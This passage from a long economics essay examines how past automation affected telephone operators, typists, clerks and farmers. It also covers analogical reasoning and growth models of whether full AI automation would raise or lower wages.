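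Feigenbaum and Gross considered several reasons why other employers might have wanted to hire more young women. Cheaper telephone service was not the reason, since telephone companies usually raised their rates when they introduced dialing. Dialing also did not make other businesses much more productive, as it saved less than an hour and a half per business telephone each year. They found no sign that young women's wages had fallen or that young women had pushed other groups out of work, though the wage data were too imprecise to rule out a change of 10 percent.

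The best-fitting explanation is that employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. Most of the growth in typing and secretarial jobs came in local industries that had not employed such workers before. For example, a doctor might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients, and "medical stenographer" became a job title in this period. Nationally, the five industries with the most secretarial workers employed 63 percent of them in 1910 and 46 percent in 1940.

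The recovery was weaker in cities that relied on manufacturing, which mostly employed men. In the cities where the Great Depression was most severe at its start, young women's employment fell after the switch to dialing. Operators' jobs were as easy to automate there as elsewhere, but fewer employers were hiring.

### Expert and inexpert tasks

Automation can raise or lower pay in an occupation that survives it. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) argue that the effect on pay depends on which tasks the machine takes over. They treat a job as a bundle of tasks that the same person has to do. Some of these tasks require training or specialized knowledge, and almost anyone can do the others.

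If a machine takes over an occupation's expert tasks, more people can do the remaining work, so employment rises and pay falls. If it takes over the easy tasks, workers spend their time on the difficult ones, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. Proofreading can be an expert task for an editorial assistant and a minor one for a professor, so a machine that proofreads may lower the assistant's pay and raise the professor's.

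Accounting clerks and inventory clerks, for example, both did routine record-keeping that computers were good at. Software took over accounting clerks' basic bookkeeping and left them to reconcile accounts and resolve discrepancies. Computers took over inventory clerks' pricing and stock tracking, which had required training, and left them mostly with counting and shelving.

| | Employed, 1980 | Employed, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
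|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

After inflation, pay rose 39 percent for accounting clerks, whose numbers fell by almost a third, and fell 13 percent for inventory clerks, whose numbers nearly tripled.

Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 American occupations. They compared official descriptions of each occupation's tasks from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks had disappeared and which were new. They measured expertise by the vocabulary of each description, on the principle that describing expert tasks takes rare words specific to one field, such as plumbing or ornithology. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson 2026), a less technical account, reports that pay rose by about 18 percent where the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard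 deviation. Employment moved in the opposite direction. Occupations that lost tasks overall also tended to shrink, whatever level of expertise those tasks required.

Autor and Thompson acknowledge that companies may have needed fewer accounting clerks because software made each one more productive, whether or not the work had become harder to qualify for. Average pay can also rise because the lowest-paid clerks leave, so the 39 percent increase is not a raise that a typical clerk of 1980 received.

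Autor and Thompson also assume that people in the occupation will still do whatever tasks remain. That is reasonable for accounting clerks but not for typists, who had few other tasks and whose managers took over the typing.

### Job postings since ChatGPT

Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey looked for the same pattern in the effects of AI by analyzing hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. According to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026), postings fell by an average of 6.1 percent in occupations where AI could do many of the tasks. Wages rose where AI could do the less skilled tasks, such as the paperwork of human resources specialists, and fell where it could do the more skilled ones, as with junior software engineers.

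*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the wage gain as slight over two and a half years. In an interview, *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work* (Singh, 2026), Klein Teeselink calls the evidence early. He compares jobs with the same number of tasks exposed to AI, so he is measuring the effect of which tasks are exposed. Some exposed jobs could gain relative to others while exposed jobs as a whole lose.

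That appears to be happening in the United States. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) finds that wages fell by 4.9 percent in highly exposed jobs relative to the least exposed, with no detectable change in employment. If AI were mainly making these jobs easier to enter, as computers did for inventory clerks, employment should also have grown. Employment may still grow later, since the inventory clerks' figures cover 38 years.

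Employers may also be reacting to what they expect AI to do. In a separate study of Britain, Klein Teeselink found that companies more exposed to AI had cut hiring, especially of junior staff. He thinks this may be because they are unsure whether they will need those workers in a few years, rather than because AI has already taken over the work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) likewise finds a gap in young people's employment in the United States but no widespread job loss.

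### Why total employment held up

The machines that displaced operators and typists could do only a narrow range of work. A dial exchange could connect a local call, but it could not do secretarial or restaurant work, and for decades telephone companies still needed operators for long-distance and emergency calls. The personal computer affected many more jobs, but people still had to decide what to write and what to do with the information it stored. Managerial, professional and technical jobs grew as clerical jobs shrank.

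The change was also slow. AT&T took almost 60 years to convert its whole network, and secretarial work has been shrinking for more than 40. So many operators left every year that much of the adjustment could happen through young women choosing other work. Older operators with years invested in the job suffered most. Autor and Thompson point out that the people who benefit from new kinds of expertise are usually not those whose skills have lost their value, and that displaced factory workers rarely became programmers.

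AI could repeat the mild outcome if it displaces one kind of office work while others grow, but this would be harder if related jobs were exposed to AI at the same time. A young woman who could not become an operator in 1930 could learn to type, because the machine that replaced operators could not type. An AI system that displaces a clerk may also be able to do bookkeeping, customer service and scheduling. Many secretaries kept their jobs after the personal computer arrived by moving from typing to organizing other people's work, but Manthorpe reports that Klein Teeselink and Carey now expect wages to fall for executive secretaries.

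## Farmers: a sector that shed workers while output rose

Typists and secretaries never made up more than a few percent of American workers, but farmers were once the majority. The United States lost about four-fifths of its farm jobs between 1910 and 2024, while farm output and total employment rose.

### Farm employment since 1800

No single source covers the whole period, so the table combines four. The figures up to 1860 come from Weiss's *U.S. Labor Force Estimates and Economic Growth, 1800-1860* (1992), those for 1870 to 1960 from Lebergott's *Labor Force and Employment, 1800–1960* (1966), and those for 1970 to 2000 from Infoplease's *Farm and Nonfarm Labor Force, 1940–2005*. The 2024 number comes from FRED's *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics* and includes forestry and fishing. The 2024 share assumes a workforce of about 160 million.

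| Year | Farm workers (millions) | Share of workers | Year | Farm workers (millions) | Share of workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 1.27 | 74.4% | 1910 | 11.77 | 31.4% |
| 1810 | 1.69 | 72.3% | 1920 | 10.79 | 25.9% |
| 1820 | 2.25 | 71.4% | 1930 | 10.56 | 21.6% |
| 1830 | 2.98 | 69.8% | 1940 | 9.58 | 17.0% |
| 1840 | 3.88 | 67.2% | 1950 | 7.87 | 12.0% |
| 1850 | 4.89 | 59.7% | 1960 | 5.97 | 8.1% |
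| 1860 | 6.30 | 55.8% | 1970 | 3.46 | 4.4% |
| 1870 | 6.79 | 52.5% | 1980 | 3.36 | 3.4% |
| 1880 | 8.92 | 51.3% | 1990 | 3.22 | 2.7% |
| 1890 | 9.96 | 42.7% | 2000 | 2.46 | 1.8% |
| 1900 | 11.68 | 40.2% | 2024 | 2.25 | about 1.4% |

Farming fell to half of all jobs close to 1880, although some published accounts give 1850. Lebergott put the share at 55 percent in 1850, and Weiss raised that to 60 percent, mainly by assigning to farming many people the census had listed only as laborers. For 1880, Lebergott's figure is 51.3 percent, while the U.S. Census Bureau's *Comparative Occupation Statistics, 1870-1930* counts 8,584,810 farm workers out of 17,392,099 workers, or 49.4 percent. If the share fell evenly between censuses, it passed one half in 1878 on the Census Bureau's figures and in 1882 on Lebergott's.

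Polemic Paine's figure of nine in ten workers in farming for 1790 looks too high. Weiss estimates 74 percent for 1800, and the share then took forty years to fall another 7 points.

The number of American farm workers kept growing until 1910, three decades after farming stopped employing a majority of workers. The population was growing, and American farmers were selling wheat abroad. Between 1860 and 1880, American farm employment rose by half, while in Britain, where farmers had to compete with that wheat, it fell by 15 percent.

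Farm output grew throughout. Between 1800 and 1860 the number of farm workers rose fivefold and output per worker rose by roughly 30 percent. According to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Agricultural Productivity in the United States*, farms in 2023 produced 3.1 times as much as in 1948 with 76 percent less labor and 28 percent less land. They also used 109 percent more purchased materials and services, such as fertilizer and fuel, so some of the work had moved to other industries.

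### How rising productivity can cut jobs or create them

As with typed pages, whether a more productive sector needs fewer workers depends on the price elasticity of demand for its product. Suppose each worker comes to produce *A* times as much, and the price falls in step to 1/*A* of its old level. If the elasticity is *ε*, buyers take *A*^*ε* times as much. The labor needed is total output divided by output per worker, so it changes by a factor of

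*A*^*ε* / *A* = *A*^(*ε* − 1)

When productivity doubles, the results are as follows.

| Elasticity | Output | Labor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | up 41% | down 29% |
| 1 | up 100% | unchanged |
| 1.5 | up 183% | up 41% |

The formula assumes that the whole productivity gain goes to buyers as lower prices. If owners keep the price unchanged and take the gain as profit, people buy no more than before, and doubling productivity halves the number of jobs whatever the elasticity of demand.

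People can eat only so much, so the elasticity of demand for food is low. Western Livestock Journal's *US labor productivity per hours worked has grown* (2022) reports that output per farm worker grew 16-fold between 1948 and 2017, while output nearly tripled and hours worked fell by more than 80 percent. The American population more than doubled meanwhile, so output per American rose by about a third. An elasticity of about 0.1 would produce that result, since 16^0.1 is 1.32.

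This estimate is rough. Farm prices fell relative to other prices, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Agricultural Productivity Growth in the United States, 1948-2011*, but not by a factor of 16, because labor is only part of what a farm pays for. If we instead use output per unit of all inputs, which nearly tripled between 1948 and 2023, the elasticity is about 0.3. Both estimates are far below one and probably still too high, because rising incomes and foreign buyers also account for some of the extra output.

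The elasticity of demand depends on the seller as well as the product. World food consumption rises little when prices fall, but buyers readily switch from one country's wheat to another's, so American farming could add workers in the 1860s and 1870s while British farming lost them.

### Coal, horses and farmers

The economist William Stanley Jevons described the opposite case in *The Coal Question* (1865). As steam engines came to need less coal for the same work, Britain burned more coal, a result now called the Jevons paradox. The formula above applies with coal in place of labor. DeLong puts the efficiency of steam engines at 0.5 percent around 1750 and 2 percent in 1800. That fourfold gain would halve coal use if the elasticity were 0.5 and double it if the elasticity were 1.5. The elasticity was high because cheaper steam power made many new uses worthwhile.

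DeLong points out that this cannot go on forever. With an elasticity of 1.5, people spend 41 percent more on a product each time its price halves. A product that starts at 5 percent of their budget would take up all of it before the ninth halving, so demand must become less elastic before then.

Annie Lowrey asks whether a worker is coal or a horse as a guide to which jobs will still exist in five years. Her article says that people can be both, because AI will affect different workers differently. The test helps distinguish workers whom AI makes more productive from those it replaces, but farmers fit neither description. The tractor replaced the horse and made the farmer more productive, just as better engines made coal more productive. Most farmers still had to leave farming, because people did not want enough extra food to keep them all busy.

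If AI makes programmers five times as productive, demand for them might therefore rise, as it did for coal, or fall, as it did for farmers. If the price elasticity of demand for software is 1.5, there would be work for more than twice as many programmers, and if it is 0.5, for fewer than half as many. DeLong observes that demand for software has so far grown each time programming became easier, which is evidence for the higher figure but not for how long it will last.

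Coal is also a poor stand-in for workers because miners did much worse than coal itself. Coal companies spent nearly a century reducing the labor needed to dig it, according to *Four Horsemen of Technological Change*, a post on the Progress Forum, and mining regions such as West Virginia declined.

### Pushed off the land or drawn to the towns

Economists distinguish two reasons why workers leave farming. Under labor push, better farm technology reduces the number of people farms need. Under labor pull, better industrial technology raises pay in towns and attracts people who could have stayed. Both reduce farm employment, but push tends to lower farm wages, while pull tends to raise them and may lead farmers to buy machines because workers have become expensive.

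Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke (2011), in *Structural Change Out of Agriculture*, compared the pull of jobs elsewhere with the push of rising farm productivity, using data on 12 industrialized countries since the nineteenth century. Pull was stronger until 1920 and push after 1960. Storesletten, Zhao and Zilibotti (2019), in *Business Cycle during Structural Change*, find that workers leave farming faster in booms and more slowly in recessions, which also suggests that jobs elsewhere matter a lot.

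Studies disagree about why hand picking declined in the American cotton harvest. Peterson and Kislev (1986), in *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect*, estimated that higher wages outside farming caused 79 percent of the decline and cheaper machine harvesting only 21 percent. *Technological Unemployment in Agriculture*, a 2001 working paper based on newly reconstructed data, found instead that machines, falling cotton prices and government farm programs together mattered more than wages outside farming. *Better Opportunities or Worse?* (2005), which covers 12 cotton states from 1949 to 1964, found that all four causes were important.

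The later work makes it hard to accept that pickers left mainly by choice. But cheaper machines were only one of the things pushing them out, and a drop in the price of cotton would have reduced jobs even without new machines.

### Who lost

Hired hands and farmers' relatives left farming first. According to Census Bureau figures, the number of farm owners and tenants fell by 2 percent between 1910 and 1930, while the number of other farm workers, mostly laborers, fell by 18 percent. The laborers included unpaid family members, so part of this decline came from sons and daughters taking other work.

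In the South, many of those who left were Black sharecroppers, tenants who paid their rent with part of the crop. Living History Farm's *Cotton Harvesting* reports that the rural Black population of the South fell by 21 percent between 1940 and 1950. Defense jobs in the North probably explain much of the early migration, because the first successful mechanical picker dates from 1942 and wartime limits on steel delayed its production. Millions more cotton workers left after the war, when machines were spreading.

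National totals show little about what happened to older farmers. A 55-year-old who gave up a farm for a worse job in town, or for no job, is counted only as one fewer farm worker. Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, note that only a handful of studies measure past technological unemployment, and the results of those that trace individuals are not encouraging. When British bootmaking mechanized, about 150,000 jobs were lost and 142,000 gained, so employment in the industry barely changed, but the old bootmakers did not get the new jobs.

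### The pace of occupational change

Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, measured how fast the mix of American jobs has changed since 1880. They sorted workers into 20 broad groups and added up the absolute changes in each group's share of employment over a decade, a total they call "churn". Between 2012 and 2022, for example, sales jobs fell from 10.8 to 9.1 percent of employment and business jobs rose from 4.4 to 5.8 percent, adding 3.1 points to churn. If one percent of the workforce moves from farms to offices, churn rises by two points, because the move changes both shares.

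The most volatile period was 1940 to 1970, when farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 percentage points and transportation's fell from 15 to 8 percent as cars replaced railroads. Between 1880 and 1900, farming's share fell by nearly 8 points, and churn was higher than in any decade of the computer age. The study has no data for 1890, so this figure covers twenty years and may exaggerate the pace. The least volatile period was 1990 to 2017.

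Farming's share of employment fell by about 4 percentage points a decade from 1880 to 1970. Deming and colleagues start from a little over 40 percent, well below the census figure, because they count only people aged 18 to 64, while the census counted workers as young as ten. They conclude that AI, if it disrupts the labor market, will take decades to do so. They also found signs of recent acceleration, as the share of jobs in office and administrative support fell by 22 percent between 2012 and 2022, after falling by 12 percent in the decade before.

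The case for a slow transition is based on technologies that people had to install. Only 3 percent of American homes had electric light in 1899, twenty years after Edison's bulb, and half of factory capacity lacked electricity in the early 1920s. Companies adopting AI must also reorganize their work, but they can start using it without rebuilding their factories, so the delay could be shorter.

High churn does not have to mean hardship. The Economist notes that wages rose in the mid-twentieth century, when job disruption was at times more than twice today's level. Churn measures how many jobs moved between groups, not whether the people who held them found others. It also leaves out the difficulty of moving, which for farm workers usually meant leaving home for a city.

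### The Engels pause

Industrial Britain is the best-known case in which new technology seemed to enrich owners for decades before it helped workers. Wages adjusted for consumer prices hardly rose between 1790 and 1840, while the economy grew and capitalists made large profits. Economic historians call this the Engels pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the slums of Manchester in the 1840s.

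The Economist reviews reasons to doubt that machines were responsible. Wages had grown no faster in the half-century before 1790. Steam power spread slowly, and by 1830 the country had only about 160,000 horsepower of it, as much as a thousand modern cars. The mix of occupations changed little until the 1850s. The population was growing so fast that the demographer Tony Wrigley thought it remarkable that purchasing power rose at all.

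Estimates of real wage growth also depend on the price index. Historians usually compare wages with the prices of what workers bought, much of it food, which war and tariffs on imported grain made expensive. Wages look much better when compared with the prices of what Britain produced. Suppose wages rise by 20 percent, factory prices stay the same and food prices rise by 20 percent. Workers' pay then buys more of the goods they make but no more food. On this reading, politicians were more to blame than employers, and the economic historian Nicholas Crafts wrote that the period was "not a template" for technology that greatly reduces labor's share of income.

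That is a good reason not to cite British wages as proof that AI will enrich only its owners, but it is weaker evidence that displaced workers were unharmed. Schneider and Vipond describe the end of hand spinning, which employed up to 20 percent of women and children in Britain in the late eighteenth century. Machines eliminated the work, few other jobs replaced it, and the losses lasted at least into the 1830s. The Economist's claim that no technology has ever put large numbers out of work for long is therefore too strong. Many accounts of the period missed most of the spinners because they looked mainly at men's unemployment.

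### Choosing which history to use

Schneider and Vipond argue that forecasters should choose past cases by the size of the change. Recent cases share more of today's conditions, but large changes are rare, so a class of recent cases may contain only small changes. An economist in 1750 with excellent data on the previous few decades could not have predicted the next century. Schneider and Vipond suggest that the first industrial revolution, from about 1750 to 1850, may be the only precedent for AI, because it replaced human muscle and dexterity on a large scale and AI developers aim to replace human thinking.

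Their other reasons are that labor-replacing technology has come in repeated waves for 250 years, and that only old cases are complete, since the full effects on a displaced worker's children cannot appear in data from the past ten years.

This is a sensible way to choose a reference class, but it requires knowing how large the effects of AI will be, which is much of what forecasters disagree about. Someone who expects AI to resemble the personal computer would apply the same rule and choose the typists. The rule also leaves very few cases. History is more useful for correcting false generalizations, such as the belief that displaced workers usually move into the new jobs, than for supplying a base rate.

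### How far the farmers' history reassures

On the reassuring reading, farming shed its workers slowly and other sectors needed them. The record mostly supports the claim that the decline was slow. If a working life lasts about forty years, roughly 2.5 percent of workers retire each year, so an occupation that nobody joins shrinks by about 22 percent in a decade. Farm employment fell by 18 percent in the 1940s and 24 percent in the 1950s, so retirement and children choosing other work could have accounted for nearly all of the decline. In the 1960s it fell by 37 percent on Infoplease's figures, so many people must have left farming in mid-career.

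Farm workers left at a good time to find other work. Jobs outside farming grew by 14.9 million in the 1960s, more than seven for every farm job lost. The ratio was similar between 1910 and 1960, when the farm workforce fell by 5.8 million and the rest of the labor force grew by 42.4 million.

Farm employment fell by only 9 percent in the 1930s, when towns had few jobs to offer and people stayed on the land. Lebergott attributes part of the steep fall that followed to a drop in disguised unemployment, meaning that fewer people counted as farm workers while having little useful work to do. Higher farm productivity did not by itself create jobs elsewhere, and without those jobs surplus workers stayed on farms, often in poverty.

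Farming still needs some people. Hired employment in American agriculture rose from 1.07 million jobs in 2010 to 1.18 million in 2024, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Employment in U.S. agriculture grew 10 percent between 2010 and 2024*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects wage and salary jobs in agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting to rise 1.5 percent between 2025 and 2035. But machines cannot yet do these jobs cheaply, and only about one worker in a hundred holds one.

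Farmers' children could move to factories and offices, and would-be telephone operators could learn to type, because the machines that took over farm work and switchboards could not do those other jobs. The history of farming therefore gives no evidence about what happens when machines can also do the jobs that workers would move to.

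## Which features decide the outcome

Horses fared worse than typists and farmers, apparently because they had no other work to move to. But the three cases differ in many other ways, so a forecaster needs a method for identifying which differences affected the outcomes.

### What makes an analogy a good one

An argument by analogy infers that something known about one case, the source, also holds for another, the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) cites Thomas Reid, who in 1785 listed what other planets have in common with Earth. They orbit the sun and turn on their axes, and several have moons, so Reid thought they might also have inhabitants. The similarities were real, but nobody knew which of them life on Earth depended on, so a longer list would not have helped much.

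The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 that, in an argument by analogy, the shared features must be causally connected in the source case to the feature being inferred in the target. With only three cases, many differences separate horses from typists and farmers equally well, and this requirement rules out most of them. For example, horses have four legs and cannot vote, but neither fact made engines cheaper than horses.

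Hesse also required that the target not lack any essential feature of the source, meaning one closely tied to the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that what counts as essential depends on the conclusion. For example, the right to vote, which people have and horses lack, does not change what an hour of someone's work is worth to an employer, but it may decide whether people who lose their wages get an income some other way. It therefore breaks the analogy with horses in an argument about poverty but not in one about wages.

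In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements are alike. On this view, a clerk can be compared to a horse without resembling one, provided AI relates to the clerk as the tractor did to the horse. Gentner's 1983 theory of structure mapping also favors analogies that carry over a large, connected system of relations.

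But an analogy with more matching features can be a weaker argument. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that there could be life on Mars. Mars today is frozen, so it resembles Antarctica more than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, but cold makes life less likely. Similarly, matching feed with groceries and stallions with universities makes a comparison between horses and people more vivid, but doesn't make its conclusion more likely.

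Paul Bartha's 2010 approach is the most useful here because it starts from the explanation of the source case. For example, of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, so one might guess that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. Bartha would list everything the proof about rectangles relies on and check whether anything on the list is known to have no counterpart in three dimensions. For horses, the equivalent of the proof is an account of how engines made them unprofitable, and a forecaster would check which steps of that account would fail for people.

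These features don't amount to a formula. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has formulated an acceptable rule for analogical inference, and the philosopher John Norton argues that each analogy depends on particular facts about its subject. An analogy may show only that an idea deserves investigation, without indicating how probable it is. The history of the horse is at least enough reason to investigate the idea that a kind of labor can lose its market.

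### Five features of the three cases

Three cases are too few to identify causes statistically, but each lasted long enough to allow comparisons between different periods within it. American horses had the same needs in 1930 as in 1880 and were no more able to retrain, yet their numbers were growing in the earlier period and collapsing in the later one. Traits that stayed the same cannot explain that change by themselves. The obvious difference is that engines had spread from a few uses to most. Roads and farm wages had also changed, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of engines.

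In the other two histories, the outcome depended on how easily people could move to other work. When telephone exchanges switched to dial, established operators suffered lasting losses, but young women entering work did not. Farm workers left the land faster in the 1960s than in the 1930s, when towns had few jobs.

| Feature | Horses | Typists and telephone operators | Farmers |
|---|---|---|---|
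| Breadth of substitution | A few uses before 1900, nearly all by the early 1940s | Typing or connecting calls, and little else | Many field tasks, but machines still needed drivers |
| Ability to move to other work | Good before 1900, none afterward | Good for young entrants, poor for operators over 25 | Good when towns were hiring, poor in the 1930s |
| Response of demand | Strong for transport, but engines met it | Strong for documents, until managers did their own typing | Weak, because people can eat only so much |
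| Growth of productivity in remaining uses | Little, once owners invested in engines instead | Mixed, judging by pay, which rose for accounting clerks and fell for inventory clerks | Sixteenfold per farm worker, 1948–2017 |
| Upkeep cost | Fell, but earnings fell further | Rarely a factor, since other jobs paid almost as well | Below town wages, though some stayed on farms in poverty |
| Outcome | 88% fewer on farms, 1915–1960 | Occupations shrank, total employment grew | Four-fifths of jobs gone, total employment grew |

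Breadth of substitution matters most because it largely determines how much the other features matter. Strong demand doesn't help workers if machines do the extra work, and neither does moving to other work that machines can already do. Workers may also move to work that doesn't exist yet. *The Race Between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2017) presents a model in which automation reduces employment and may reduce wages, while new tasks that suit people better than machines have the opposite effects. Horses also had new tasks of this kind, such as pulling carts to railway stations, until trucks could do them.

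Demand determines how many people an occupation employs, while productivity affects what the remaining workers earn. Tabarrok notes that farmers still make a good living although food has become much cheaper, because machines let each of them produce much more. The cost of upkeep matters only when earnings have fallen a long way, but at that point workers end up with no work at all instead of lower pay.

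### One model for three outcomes

A simple model can tie these features together. Suppose there are two ways to produce things. In staffed production, people work with equipment. In unstaffed production, machines work without any people. Total output is

*Y* = *A*ₕ *K*ₕ^*a* *L*^(1−*a*) + *A*ᵣ *K*ᵣ

Here *L* is the number of workers, *K*ₕ is the capital they work with, and *K*ᵣ is the capital in unstaffed production. *A*ₕ and *A*ᵣ measure how productive the staffed and unstaffed methods are. The exponent *a* is the share of staffed output that goes to the owners of the equipment, usually about a third.

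Owners put their capital where it earns most. If both methods are in use, an extra unit of capital must therefore add the same amount in either:

*a* *A*ₕ (*L*/*K*ₕ)^(1−*a*) = *A*ᵣ

Solving for the equipment each worker has gives

*K*ₕ/*L* = (*a* *A*ₕ/*A*ᵣ)^(1/(1−*a*))

As unstaffed machines improve, owners move capital to them and workers have less equipment. In a competitive market the wage is what one more worker adds to output, (1−*a*) *A*ₕ (*K*ₕ/*L*)^*a*. Substituting the expression for equipment per worker gives

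*w* = *c* × (*A*ₕ / *A*ᵣ^*a*)^(1/(1−*a*))

where *c* depends only on *a*. If *a* is one third, the wage is proportional to *A*ₕ^1.5 / *A*ᵣ^0.5, so it grows at about 1.5 times the growth rate of *A*ₕ minus half the growth rate of *A*ᵣ. Wages hold steady if *A*ₕ grows a third as fast as *A*ᵣ. If *A*ₕ grows by 2 percent a year and *A*ᵣ by 10 percent, wages fall by about 2 percent a year and halve in just under forty years.

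For example, an economy might have one worker and eight units of capital, with *A*ₕ = 1 and *a* = 1/3. When the worker uses all eight units, one more would add 1/12 to output, so nobody builds unstaffed machines until *A*ᵣ exceeds 1/12. The table compares *A*ᵣ = 1/12 with *A*ᵣ = 1/3.

| | *A*ᵣ = 1/12 | *A*ᵣ = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital the worker uses | 8 | 1 |
| Capital in unstaffed production | 0 | 7 |
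| Total output | 2.00 | 3.33 |
| Wage | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Labor's share of output | 67% | 20% |

Output rises by two-thirds and the wage halves. The wage is measured in goods, so it already accounts for lower prices. Extra saving would not raise it, because a ninth unit of capital would go into unstaffed production. To keep the old wage, staffed production would have to become 59 percent more productive.

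The wage also gives no warning, because it does not change while *A*ᵣ is rising toward 1/12, even if unstaffed machines are improving very quickly.

For horses, *L* is the number of animals, and a tractor counts as unstaffed because it needs no horse. Tractors improved much faster than horse-drawn methods after 1915, and owners moved their capital into tractors until the value of a horse's work no longer covered its upkeep.

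A dial telephone exchange also needed almost no staff, but it could only connect calls. Once there were enough exchanges to handle every call, another would have earned nothing. Dial exchanges therefore took a limited amount of capital, and the offices and restaurants that hired young women could still equip these workers. A general substitute for human labor can keep drawing capital away from workers, because it can produce whatever people want next.

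For people, the tractor was part of staffed production because it needed a driver, so it raised *A*ₕ. Wages could therefore rise across the economy while farms shed workers. Farm jobs disappeared because demand for food was weak, which a one-product model cannot represent.

Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, uses essentially the same model to argue that economic theory alone cannot determine whether full automation would raise or lower wages. The effect depends on which kind of technology grows faster, and by how much. This is a fair reading of the algebra, but a forecaster still has to estimate both growth rates, and nobody has a long record of *A*ᵣ for machines that can do everything.

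### Checking the model against larger ones

The two-method model assumes one good, capital that can move freely between the two methods, and no tasks reserved for people. Economists' more detailed models of the approach to full automation show which of the two-method model's results depend on these assumptions.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time, and only people can do the rest. Every task is needed, and one can't easily replace another. As long as people are scarce relative to machines, automation at first raises wages because it makes the economy more productive. Later it lowers them because people crowd into the few tasks that are left.

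In one example, with ten times as much capital as labor, wages rise until about 80 percent of tasks are automated and then fall by about 85 percent. Wages are lowest when machines can do ten tasks in eleven and only people can do the rest.

Capital can delay this fall. Newly automated tasks attract investment, and more capital makes people scarcer, so wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to saving. In Korinek and Suh's main numerical example, if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1 percent a year, wages grow by 2 percent a year in the long run. Wage growth peaks at 18 percent a year when the share shrinks by 9 percent a year, and drops to 6 percent when it shrinks by 15 percent. If the share shrinks by more than 18 percent a year, saving can't keep up with automation and wages fall to a fixed level. These figures assume that capital working alone produces half its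 own value every year, which is very generous, so the pattern is more informative than the numbers.

Korinek and Suh also simulate full automation within 20 years and within five. In both cases wages collapse before automation is complete, after about three years in the five-year case. In another simulation, AI automates many tasks at once but leaves a long tail of difficult ones. Wages collapse, then start to grow again around the ninth year, once enough capital has accumulated. A sharp fall in pay would therefore not prove that people were in the same position as horses.

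Korinek and Suh find that wages after full automation would settle at a low level. Trammell argues that this level follows from an arbitrary choice about how to extend today's economy to a fully automated one, and reports that Korinek agreed there was no particular justification for that choice. The level at which wages settle is therefore much less certain than the result that they rise and then fall.

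*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that the economy is still in the phase where more automation raises average wages, though it might lower wages in some sectors.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all work and computing power keeps growing. Growth in this economy depends on bottleneck work, such as producing energy, while supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality, can stay fixed. Computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work, and a worker's pay settles at or below the value of the computing power that could replace them. Wages stop growing while output keeps growing, so labor's share of income falls toward zero.

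Restrepo also concludes that total wages never fall below their level before AI, which appears to contradict the two-method model. The proof is that a few workers could set up a zone without AI and produce as they did before. They would earn at least their old wages there, so in an efficient economy they must already earn at least as much outside it.

The results differ because people in Restrepo's starting economy work without capital, so the zone needs only people. In the example above, each worker needs eight units of equipment, and unstaffed production now pays four times as much for each unit. Restrepo accepts that the proof fails if the zone must compete for other scarce resources, but expects the damage to be limited because AI would also expand the supply of resources such as energy. A zone without tractors would not have saved the horse, because the land and labor needed to feed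 and tend each animal had better uses. Whether people resemble horses depends on how much their work relies on equipment, land or energy that machines could use more profitably.

Restrepo's account faces two other objections. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people would remain essential because someone has to verify what machines produce and accept liability for it. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that human labor persists, even with unlimited computing power, if at least one essential physical task cannot be automated. In the two-method model, either objection would mean that the supposedly unstaffed method still needed staff. Both are plausible for the next few years, but they describe limits of particular machines, as did the 1915 advice that farms would always need some horses.

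### What changes when the assumptions are dropped

When an economy has more than one good, people who save money on automated products can spend it on other things. Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026) argues that these savings have so far gone to work done by people. Most American consumer spending went to goods in 1929, and about two-thirds now goes to services. The essay calculates that if AI took 85 percent of the economy and labor received at least 30 percent of the spending on the rest, labor's share of income would be at least 4.5 percent.

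This proves that demand for human work would not disappear, but horses were displaced once their earnings fell below the cost of their upkeep, which can happen while some demand remains. If labor's share of income starts at about two-thirds, as in Korinek and Suh's calibration, and falls to 4.5 percent, output per worker must grow about fifteenfold to keep average wages unchanged. Growth that large is conceivable in an economy with so much automation, but it is an additional assumption.

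The result can also change if a model separates consumer goods from the goods businesses invest in. *Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2019) finds that new technology raises average wages if investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods, as they have in the past. Cheaper equipment usually means that each worker gets more of it. In the two-method model, however, the return on capital keeps rising with *A*ᵣ, so equipment for workers becomes more expensive to finance even if it is cheap to build. The past fall in equipment prices is therefore less reassuring about wages if machines can produce high returns without people.

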